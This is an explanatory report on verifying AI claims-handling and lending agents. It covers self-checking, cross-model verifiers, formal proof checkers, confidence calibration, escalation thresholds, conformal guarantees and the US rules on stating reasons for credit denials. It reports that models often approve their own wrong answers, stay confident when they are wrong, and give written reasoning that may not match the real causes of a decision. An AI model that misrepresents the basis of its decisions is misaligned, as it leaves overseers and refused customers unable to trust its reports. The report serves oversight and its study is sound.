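*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in a similar way. (Both papers appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.) On five sets of mathematics problems, the smallest model correctly judged 74.5% of its own answers on average, compared with 26.8% for the same model trained only to answer. The 26.8% may partly reflect the scoring. The model had to name one of three exact scores, including one for answers in the wrong format,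 and a model that had never practised this could easily be right less than 50% of the time.

In 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, separated the two kinds of training. They trained one copy of each model only to answer mathematics problems and another only to judge its own answers. They then tested how well each copy judged a different model's answers, and how many problems it could solve itself:

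| Parameters | Correct verdicts: untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to check | Problems solved: trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to answer, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the text. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, and the largest model then solved 40.3% of the problems. But the improvement in checking was much smaller in the largest model, where training to answer helped almost as much. Chen and colleagues tested no larger models and used only mathematics problems, so these results are weak evidence about a leading model that settles insurance claims.

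An insurer that wanted to train its own verifier would also need correct answers to train on. It has thousands of settled claims, but they record only what its staff decided. If the staff wrongly refused claims whenever a report mentioned old knee pain, training would reward the verifier for approving those refusals.

A correct payment can rest on a wrong judgment. *DeepSeek Math V2* addresses this problem in mathematics by training a verifier to judge whole proofs and using its verdicts to reward the model that wrote them. To do the same for claims, the insurer would need experienced handlers to mark the individual steps.

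Training can also change how a model checks. *S²R* (2025) found that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again, which risks repeating the original mistake. It therefore collected training examples in which a model checks an answer without re-solving the problem. In the knee claim, the agent could work backwards from its wrong payment of $6,320. Dividing by 0.80 and adding the $500 deductible gives $8,400, of which $8,000 is for the operation and hospital stay. That leaves $400 for physiotherapy, which the agent can compare with the current cap.

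### Finding the faulty step

A verdict on a whole claim doesn't show what to fix. An agent that starts again from step 1 may correct the mistake but get something wrong that it had right before. If it can find the first wrong step, it can keep everything before it.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find their own errors more reliably when their reasoning is divided into separate steps. It used eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. The model wrote its reasoning in steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a check found the final answer wrong, the model looked for the first faulty step, discarded it and everything after it, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps into continuous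 text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage.

The researchers first used the known answers to tell the models which solutions were wrong. The models corrected 34% more of these solutions with separate steps than with continuous text. Separate steps also helped them find a safe point to restart from. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of restarts left no earlier error in place, compared with 17% to 67% for continuous text. A restart was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer if no earlier error remained. The researchers had no expert marking of each step, so they used the combined judgment of three Claude models to identify errors.

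The claims agent already works in twenty steps, so an insurer could apply this method easily. The agent should record each step's inputs and result separately. If a check shows that step 16 used last year's cap, the agent can redo steps 16 to 18 and keep its reading of the surgeon's report.

But the insurer can't tell the agent in advance which claims are wrong. When the models had to judge their own answers, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. The whole process corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

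Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the agent's first answers are right. If an agent settles 600 of 1,000 claims correctly, checking at these rates would correct about 43 wrong decisions and make about 23 correct ones wrong. If it settles 900 correctly, checking would correct about 11 and introduce about 35 errors, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 87.6%. Corrections and new errors balance when about 73% of first answers are right. A better model would probably have better rates, so the insurer needs to measure them for its own agent.

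Repeating the check worsened its tendency to reject correct answers. Samanta and colleagues had models check and correct their answers repeatedly until they approved one or reached a limit. In later rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised far fewer of the right ones. Part of this decline may be due to selection, because answers that the model recognises as right leave the cycle, and the right answers that remain tend to be harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, an insurer faces the same risk, since each extra round is another chance to replace a correct decision.

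A cycle that stops at the first approval also gives a wrong answer several chances to pass. Suppose that the agent can't correct a particular claim and that each round independently has a catch rate *c*. The chance that the check approves a wrong answer within *k* rounds is

1 − c^k.

If a checker has a 75.7% chance of catching each wrong answer and the agent keeps producing wrong ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 24% after one round, 57% after three and 94% after ten. An insurer should therefore set a low limit on the number of rounds and refer the claim to a person when the agent reaches it.

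### Asking a second model

The insurer could instead have a different model check the agent's answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of verifier matters, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions.

They measured the benefit of a verifier by its *gain*:

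gain = (share of approved answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the agent got 90% right. The verifier approved 885 claims, and 96.6% of those were right, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. A verifier that approved every claim would have a gain of zero, but 90% of its verdicts would still be right. That is close to the first verifier's 92.5%, so comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss most of the difference between them.

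The gain also predicts how much results improve when the agent tries again after every rejection until the verifier approves an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts, and the pairs with the highest calculated gain generally improved most.

The researchers then compared three kinds of verifier: the model that had produced the answers, another model from the same family (a series such as Llama 3, whose members differ mainly in size), and a model from a different family. Self-verification had the smallest gains, a verifier from the same family did slightly better, and one from a different family did best. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

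One reason may be that strong models have already done much of the checking before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to find on a second check. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Similar models also accept each other's mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that the more closely two models' written solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. They leave the cause to future research, but shared training data is a likely explanation. Models in the same family usually learn from much of the same text, so if that text contains a common misunderstanding, all of them may learn it.

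In insurance, for example, many web pages may define a pre-existing condition as any illness with earlier symptoms. The knee patient's policy might define it more narrowly, as a condition that a doctor diagnosed or treated in the two years before the policy began. An agent that relies on the common definition would refuse the claim because of "knee pain for some years", and a related model checking the refusal might approve it for the same reason.

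The cost of such shared errors can be calculated. Suppose that the agent's own check and a second model each miss 20% of wrong decisions. If *m* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two models each miss 20% of wrong decisions and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of wrong decisions get past both checks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure is 12%. With a correlation of 1 it is 20%, the same as with one model, so the second model adds nothing.

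Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee a low correlation, because developers often train one model on another's output. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Zhang and colleagues used, is a Qwen model trained further on text from DeepSeek-R1. An insurer should measure how often the two models miss the same errors on claims with known answers. It can also give the verifier the policy's definition and instruct it to quote that definition before judging the refusal, so that the verifier depends less on what it learned in training.

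Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects. A second model is therefore more likely to help with the arithmetic in steps 16 to 18 than with deciding whether the patient's earlier pain had the same cause as her injury. But an ordinary program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the insurer doesn't need a second model for it.

### Checking with a program

A program can check an answer without any of the model's habits or gaps in knowledge. Several kinds would be useful in a claims department:

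- A calculator repeats the arithmetic.
- A database query fetches a fact, such as the physiotherapy cap on the date of treatment.
- A rule engine applies written conditions, such as "refuse only if the decision cites a clause".
- A plan validator confirms that the agent asks other insurers before it sends the money.
- A proof checker confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before it.

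Mathematics shows how much a model can achieve with a proof checker, though claims departments rarely need one. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic computing operation that combines two grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. Mathematicians had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the minimum to be 2. The proof established that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

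The proof has two halves. In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of that half, and Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper proved that no method can do better. It is 111 pages long and relies on other new papers, so a person would need a long time to check it.

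OpenAI therefore also wrote the result in Lean, a language for stating mathematics so exactly that a small program can check each step. The release includes a short statement of the theorem for use with a tool called Comparator, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Comparator confirms that a proof establishes exactly that statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof's 592 modules, and two separately written checking programs accepted the proof (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*).

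With a checker like this, the model doesn't have to be reliable. If only one attempt in 100 produces a valid proof, the checker rejects the rest, and the model needs 100 attempts on average. Its mistakes use up computing time but don't lead to a false theorem. In the formula for wrong answers that pass a check, the catch rate is 100%, so no approved answer is wrong, however often the model fails.

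OpenAI's other mathematical results show the value of the checker. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them in October, 42% with a complete Lean proof. Within a few days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Maier writes that three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew that month contained a sign error and that none had a Lean version.

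An insurer can't copy this arrangement completely, because every policyholder needs a decision, while a mathematician can leave a problem unsolved. If a program can confirm only a third of the agent's decisions, the insurer has to handle the other two thirds another way.

### What a program can settle in the knee claim

The twenty steps of the claim differ in how much a program can check. This division assumes that the insurer keeps its policies in a database and that the hospital's bill uses standard codes:

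| Steps | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6–8, 16–18, 20: logging the claim, matching the policy, dates, caps, deductible, percentage, payment and filing | The whole step, if its inputs are right | Whether the inputs are right |
| 2, 3, 5: reading the form and the bill, requesting missing documents | Required fields are complete, the bill's lines add up to its total, and every document on a list has arrived | Whether the agent has misread an entry in a way that still adds up, or whether this claim needs an unlisted document |
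| 11, 14, 15: cover, other insurers, uncovered items | The operation is on the list of covered treatments, other insurers have replied, and charges coded as private rooms are gone | Whether the treatment was medically necessary, whether the replies are true, or whether a vague charge hides an uncovered item |
| 19: choosing the outcome | A refusal cites a clause, and a payment is within its limit | Whether the clause really applies |
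| 4, 9, 10, 12, 13: the surgeon's report, diagnosis, cause, exclusions and exceptions | Little beyond whether the agent has quoted the documents accurately | Whether the agent has understood them |

If the agent errs at 2% of steps, moving the eight steps in the first row to a program would raise the share of claims without a mistake from about 67% to 78%, because only twelve steps could still go wrong. If programs also catch half the errors in the seven steps in the middle rows, and the agent corrects them, the share rises to 84%. Most of the remaining errors would be in reading and interpretation.

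Medical necessity, for example, is hard to check exactly. Many health insurance policies pay only for treatment the patient needed. A program can confirm that insurers normally accept an operation for the surgeon's diagnosis. But two competent doctors might disagree about whether exercise would have been enough for a particular patient, because the answer depends on her scans, her earlier treatment and how well she could walk.

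The insurer could replace the question with an exact rule, such as requiring six weeks of physiotherapy before the operation. A program can apply that rule perfectly, but the rule no longer answers the original question. The insurer would refuse a patient with a torn ligament who needed surgery at once, and the program would report that the refusal was correct.

### A check proves only what someone wrote into it

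The proof about matrix multiplication has a small gap of this kind. As Maier explains, the paper's main theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The paper also gives a minimum number of operations for every size of grid, which the Lean version leaves out. Excluding division hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that it makes no difference for most number systems. But that step relies on Strassen's argument rather than the Lean proof, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know the step was needed.

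Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, which takes far less work than checking the proof. For an earlier group of ten OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read, compared with 249 pages of mathematics. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the larger collection.

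An insurer has the same task with its rules, and a mistake there affects every claim. In the knee claim, the policy subtracts the $500 deductible first and then pays 80% of the rest, which gives $6,480. If the programmer reverses the order, the program takes 80% of $8,600 and then subtracts $500, which gives $6,380. It would reject the agent's correct answer and approve the wrong one, and it would underpay every similar claim by $100, or $1 million over 10,000 claims.

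Wrong inputs cause similar trouble, for example if the program relies on an injury date that the agent misread in the surgeon's report. The hospital's admission record would be a better source, if the insurer can get it.

If the agent writes the rules used to check its program, the insurer should also have someone else review them, because the agent could misread the policy the same way in both the rules and the program. A claims expert can compare each rule with the policy wording, then run the program on a few hundred claims that staff have settled by hand. If the program applies the deductible at the wrong step, its results will differ from the staff's by exactly $100 on many claims.

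## Can a model tell which cases to hand to a person?

A model can only partly tell which cases to hand to a person. Models usually give higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, so an insurer can reduce errors by sending a person the claims where the model is least confident. But many models overstate their confidence, and they are as confident in some wrong answers as in right ones. An insurer can't rely on a model's confidence percentages until it has compared them with results on its own claims.

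### What escalation gains

Escalation, or passing a case from the model to a person, uses staff time to improve accuracy. The more claims the insurer passes to staff, the fewer errors the agent should make on the rest. The share of claims that the agent decides alone is its *coverage*. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, trace the idea of escalation back fifty years, to pattern-recognition programs that could decline to classify an item.

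Suppose an agent settles 1,000 claims, gets 50 wrong and attaches a confidence score to each. The insurer has its staff review the 200 claims with the lowest scores. If those 200 contain 70% of the errors, or 35, then 15 errors remain among the other 800 claims, an error rate of 1.9%. If the scores are unrelated to whether the agent is right, the 200 claims are in effect a random sample and contain about 10 errors. About 40 errors then remain among the other 800, so the error rate on the claims the agent decides alone is still 5%.

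In general, if *e* is the share of wrong answers, *h* the share of claims handed over and *s* the share of all errors that those claims contain, the error rate among the rest is

e(1 − s) / (1 − h).

A good score also makes reviews more productive. Staff find an error in about one of every six claims they check in the first case, compared with one in twenty in the second.

### Calibration and ranking

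Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the *expected calibration error*, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

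Escalation depends more on ranking, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated but rank its answers badly, or the reverse. If it reports 95% confidence on every claim and settles 95% of them correctly, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the insurer choose which claims to review. If it reports 60% confidence on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one, its percentages are misleading, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

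Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a milder version of the second pattern. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each. Removing problems with existing solutions or faulty wording left 87. The model's estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. It did better on the problems it had rated at 75% or more, solving 4 of 17, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71. A mathematician could use these estimates to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

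An insurer can often repair poor calibration. If the model's answers on claims with a score of 90% are right 80% of the time in tests, the insurer can change that score to 80%. Relabelling doesn't help with poor ranking, because it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

### Where a confidence score comes from

An insurer can get a score in five main ways:

| Source | How it works | Main drawback |
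|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The insurer asks for a percentage along with the answer | The number depends on how the insurer asks |
| Token probabilities | Software reads the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, in its answer | Many commercial suppliers don't provide them |
| Agreement | The model answers several times, and software counts how often the answers match | It costs several runs and misses repeated errors |
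| A second look | The model sees its own answer and judges whether it is correct | It works on some tasks and not on others |
| Internal activations | A small program, called a probe, reads the numbers inside the model as it works | It needs access to the model's internals and training on known results |

A model's own statement of its confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it can change with how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The three methods ranked the questions very differently. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but chose to pass on 27% of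 those questions.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that a score with a lower calibration error can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement between ten repeated answers. But once the researchers had adjusted stated confidence to match past results, it mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, so it would have been the better choice for escalation.

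*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually a better guide than confidence stated before, especially in mathematics, although the gains were modest. A claims agent should therefore give its confidence score after it has worked out the payment.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a strong signal of correctness, but turning on reasoning can make it slightly less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement still ranked that model's answers well on the same test, with an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning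 on and 0.95 with it off. But agreement cannot reveal an error that an agent repeats every time, such as the same wrong payment in eight runs out of eight.

### When a second look helps

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small open models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions, then take a second look and judge whether each answer was true or false. The probability a model gave to "true" served as the score. Phalod compared this with a score from the first answer alone, the average probability of its words.

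The second look helped most on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. If the model had handed the lowest-scoring fifth of its answers to a person, 27% of the remaining answers would have been wrong, compared with 37% under the simpler score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, that share fell only from 44% to 40% for the same model.

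Other models did worse with the second look. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of TinyLlama, the smallest of the five, fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Chance is 0.5, so the model scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones more often than not. An insurer relying on such scores would send many good decisions to its staff and let bad ones through.

Adding up the word probabilities instead of averaging them sometimes made the second look unnecessary. With this method, the Qwen model's error rate after the same handover was 24% on the science questions and 38% on TruthfulQA. But the method also chose its own answers, so part of the improvement may come from better answers rather than a better score.

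Phalod suggests that a model may recognise an error in its reasoning more easily than a false statement that is fluently written. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, rechecking the knee claim might lower the agent's confidence in a faulty calculation, but not in a common, incorrect definition of a pre-existing condition.

### Can the agent fix what it doubts?

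An insurer could save staff time by having the agent try again whenever its confidence is low. This works only if the agent can correct its low-confidence answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Google's Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and gave its confidence. It then received its own answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and answered again.

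Gemma flagged only 32% of its wrong answers, along with 2% of its right ones. Its stated confidence predicted fairly well which wrong answers it would flag (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than chance. But stated confidence barely predicted which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.52). When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

Gemma's internal activations contained more information than its statements. A probe that read them just after the answer achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in predicting which errors the model would flag, while the best combination of outward signals achieved 0.72. The probe was only modestly better than chance at predicting successful corrections, with an AUROC of 0.61. In a smaller Qwen model the figure was 0.77.

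Low confidence is therefore a better reason to call a person than to request another attempt. A claims agent may do better on a second attempt than Gemma, which answered from memory and couldn't look anything up, because the agent can reread the policy if it is unsure about the physiotherapy cap. But if it is unsure about "knee pain for some years", it will have no new information to use when it tries again.

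### Are reasoning models well calibrated?

Early reasoning models were generally overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated when they looked for flaws in their own reasoning in a fresh session, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less well calibrated.

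Longer reasoning raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 11 percentage points and reduced the calibration error. On obscure factual questions, it hardly improved accuracy and made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Mei and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning improves calibration where it improves accuracy.

Results for newer models are better on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. More reasoning helped GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low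 effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. But five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest.

One group of questions required information the models did not have, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models mostly treated their answers as guesses, stating about 25% confidence. The knee claim is a harder test of this ability because the documents look complete and nothing in the task indicates that a fact is missing.

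Ibrahim and Zaki compared still newer models on social-science tasks, such as judging whether a message is polite. They asked each model for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the median result across 15 tasks for four leading models:

| Model | Calibration error | Share of answers with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Average accuracy across all thresholds |
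|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% | 80% |

With a threshold of 90%, an organisation would get much safer decisions from Fable than from Gemini, but it would have to review far more cases. The last column averages the accuracy of the accepted answers as the threshold moves from very strict to very loose, and here the two models are equal. Gemini's percentages are less trustworthy, but an organisation could get results similar to Fable's by using its own tests to set a stricter threshold for Gemini. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, which ran at low reasoning effort.

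A model with a good sense of its own accuracy may still hand over too many or too few cases. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a game in which models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose ability they had seen. A score of 1 meant that a model passed exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 meant that its choices were unrelated to whether it would be right. Most models showed some self-knowledge, but the best score was 0.32. Grok-3 passed too many questions to its teammate and GPT-4.1 too few. These models are now old. An insurer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the model's confidence score with a threshold and decide when to ask a person.

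### Why a threshold fails on new cases

A threshold depends on the cases the insurer used to choose it. Suppose that in tests, 90% of the claims above the threshold were simple bills, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% involved an earlier illness, with an error rate of 10%. The overall error rate was 1.9%. The insurer then starts selling to older customers, and claims involving an earlier illness rise to 40% of those above the threshold. The agent handles each kind of claim as well as before, but its overall error rate rises to 4.6%.

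Differences between tasks can be much larger. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. When it identified figures of speech, 97.5% of its answers with at least 90% confidence were right. When it rated empathy in support conversations, 78% of its answers had at least 90% confidence, but only 38% of those were right, hardly better than its accuracy on the whole task.

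The researchers did not foresee where the score would fail. They expected Jev's calibration to be poor on Indian English dialect, but it was better there than on any other task. They recommend checking a small set of expert-labelled examples for each new task before trusting a threshold. An insurer would therefore test travel claims separately from claims for knee operations.

A new model also needs a new threshold. Althoubi used results from Google's Gemma 3 models to combine six signals into one score, then applied that score to the Olmo 3 models. The calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score built on Olmo 3's own results. In most such transfers, the ranking of answers worsened much less than the calibration.

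### The errors that escalation misses

An agent that escalates only the cases it is unsure about won't escalate an error it is confident in. For example, an agent that takes the physiotherapy cap from last year's policy has little reason to doubt its answer and may well report 98% confidence. If it answers again, it will probably use the same document. It may also approve the wrong answer on review, since Jin and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own wrong answers.

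Confident errors are common in work that resembles claims handling. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented finance and insurance documents, some of them irrelevant. The models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers marked wrong. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional correction for correct answers that the scoring program had rejected, for example because they used a different date format.

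Sánchez's detailed results make it possible to calculate what would have happened if two of the models had handed over every answer below 90% confidence:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Answers handed over | 5 | 37 |
| Errors among those handed over | 4 of 26 | 14 of 23 |
| Error rate before escalation | 21% | 19% |
| Error rate among the rest | 19% | 11% |

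GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more, so handing its less confident answers to a person barely changed its error rate. Fable's confidence scores were more useful, but nearly a third of its answers would have gone to a person, and one in nine of the rest would still have been wrong. The counts are small and come from the original scoring, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact rates.

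To find confident errors, the insurer needs checks that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as random review or fixed approval triggers like a payment limit. In the earlier example, 15 errors remained among 800 claims, so a handler who checked 100 of those claims at random would expect to find about two. That would leave about 13 errors uncorrected, but it would show the insurer that such errors exist.

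### Guarantees and their assumptions

Statistical methods can limit the error rate even if the confidence score is poor, but they then hand more cases to a person, perhaps nearly all of them.

The most direct method is to fix a threshold, draw a random sample of claims above it and have experts decide them independently. If the agent got 5 of 500 wrong, its observed error rate is 1%, but the insurer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.1%. The insurer must not try twenty thresholds on the same sample and keep the best, since the best result may be due to chance. It can instead choose the threshold on one sample and test it on another, or start with the strictest threshold, loosen it in preset steps and stop at the first one that fails.

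*Conformal prediction* instead produces a set of possible outcomes for each claim. For a choice between paying and refusing, with a 5% limit on missed outcomes, it works like this:

1. The insurer collects 999 past claims for which it knows the right outcome.
2. For each claim, it records 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right outcome.
3. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the 950th. Suppose this is 0.7.
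4. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome to which the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.
5. If only one outcome is left, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

If the agent gives 95% to paying and 5% to refusing, it pays. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both outcomes remain and the claim goes to a person. For a limit *α* and *n* past claims, the position in step 3 is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The set then contains the right outcome for at least 95% of new claims on average.

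This guarantee covers all claims, including those that people decide, but an insurer could easily mistake it for a limit on errors in the agent's own decisions. A set that contains both outcomes can't be wrong. If the agent hands over 200 of 1,000 claims because their sets contain both outcomes, all 50 misses permitted by the insurer's 5% limit can fall among the other 800. The error rate among the agent's own decisions could then be 6.3%.

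*Conformal risk control* can limit the share of all claims that the agent both decides alone and gets wrong. The insurer lowers the threshold as far as it can while keeping

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

within the limit, where *k* is the number of such errors among *n* past claims. With 1,000 past claims and a limit of 1.5%, it can accept at most 14. If the agent decides 80% of new claims alone, a rate of 1.5% of all claims is again 1.9% of its own decisions. This limit, too, holds on average over many possible samples of past claims, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too loose.

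Both conformal methods assume past and new claims are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. The insurer that began selling to older customers broke this assumption, and a fraudster who learns which claims the agent pays without review would break it too. The direct method has the same weakness, since its sample represents only the claims the insurer drew it from.

The insurer also needs to know the right outcomes. If it treats its staff's past decisions as the right outcomes, it limits only how often the agent disagrees with the staff.

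To give a small group, such as customers with disabilities, the same protection, the insurer has to choose a threshold using that group's claims alone. With a 1.5% limit, conformal risk control requires at least 66 past claims from the group before the agent can decide any, and even then only if the agent made no errors above the threshold.

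## Does a model's written reasoning show why it decided as it did?

A model's written reasoning shows only part of why it decided as it did. Reading it helps an observer predict the model's other decisions, but details the model never mentions can also change the outcome. A lender therefore can't copy the reasons for a refusal from the written reasoning and assume they are the true ones. A better test is to change a detail of the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

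### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and sets out what lenders must tell people they refuse credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

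The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But if a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender must give every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness.

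A conventional credit score makes it fairly easy to list the main reasons for a denial. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If she got 10 points for income against an average of 35, and 20 for length of residence against an average of 25, the lender lists income first. A language model has no table of points to compare. For decisions based on judgment instead of a score, the official interpretation of Regulation B refers to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but no person makes an autonomous decision.

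The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026 and left this duty unchanged. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion, or deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for one. Under the new rule, a gap in approval rates is no longer enough to show a violation, so it matters more which facts influenced each decision. (The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still allows claims based on effects.)

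In 2023 the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those reasons were accurate. It has since archived that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, but the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons.

Regulation B covers credit, not insurance claims. But an insurer that refuses the knee claim still has to justify the refusal to the customer, and its auditors will want to reconstruct each step.

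### The log, the trace and the cause

An action log records what the agent did. The software around the agent writes the log, not the model, so the log can be exact about which document the agent opened, what each tool returned, and when the agent sent the money. When the agent underpays the knee claim by $160, the log shows that the agent opened last year's policy at step 16, which is enough to find the mistake.

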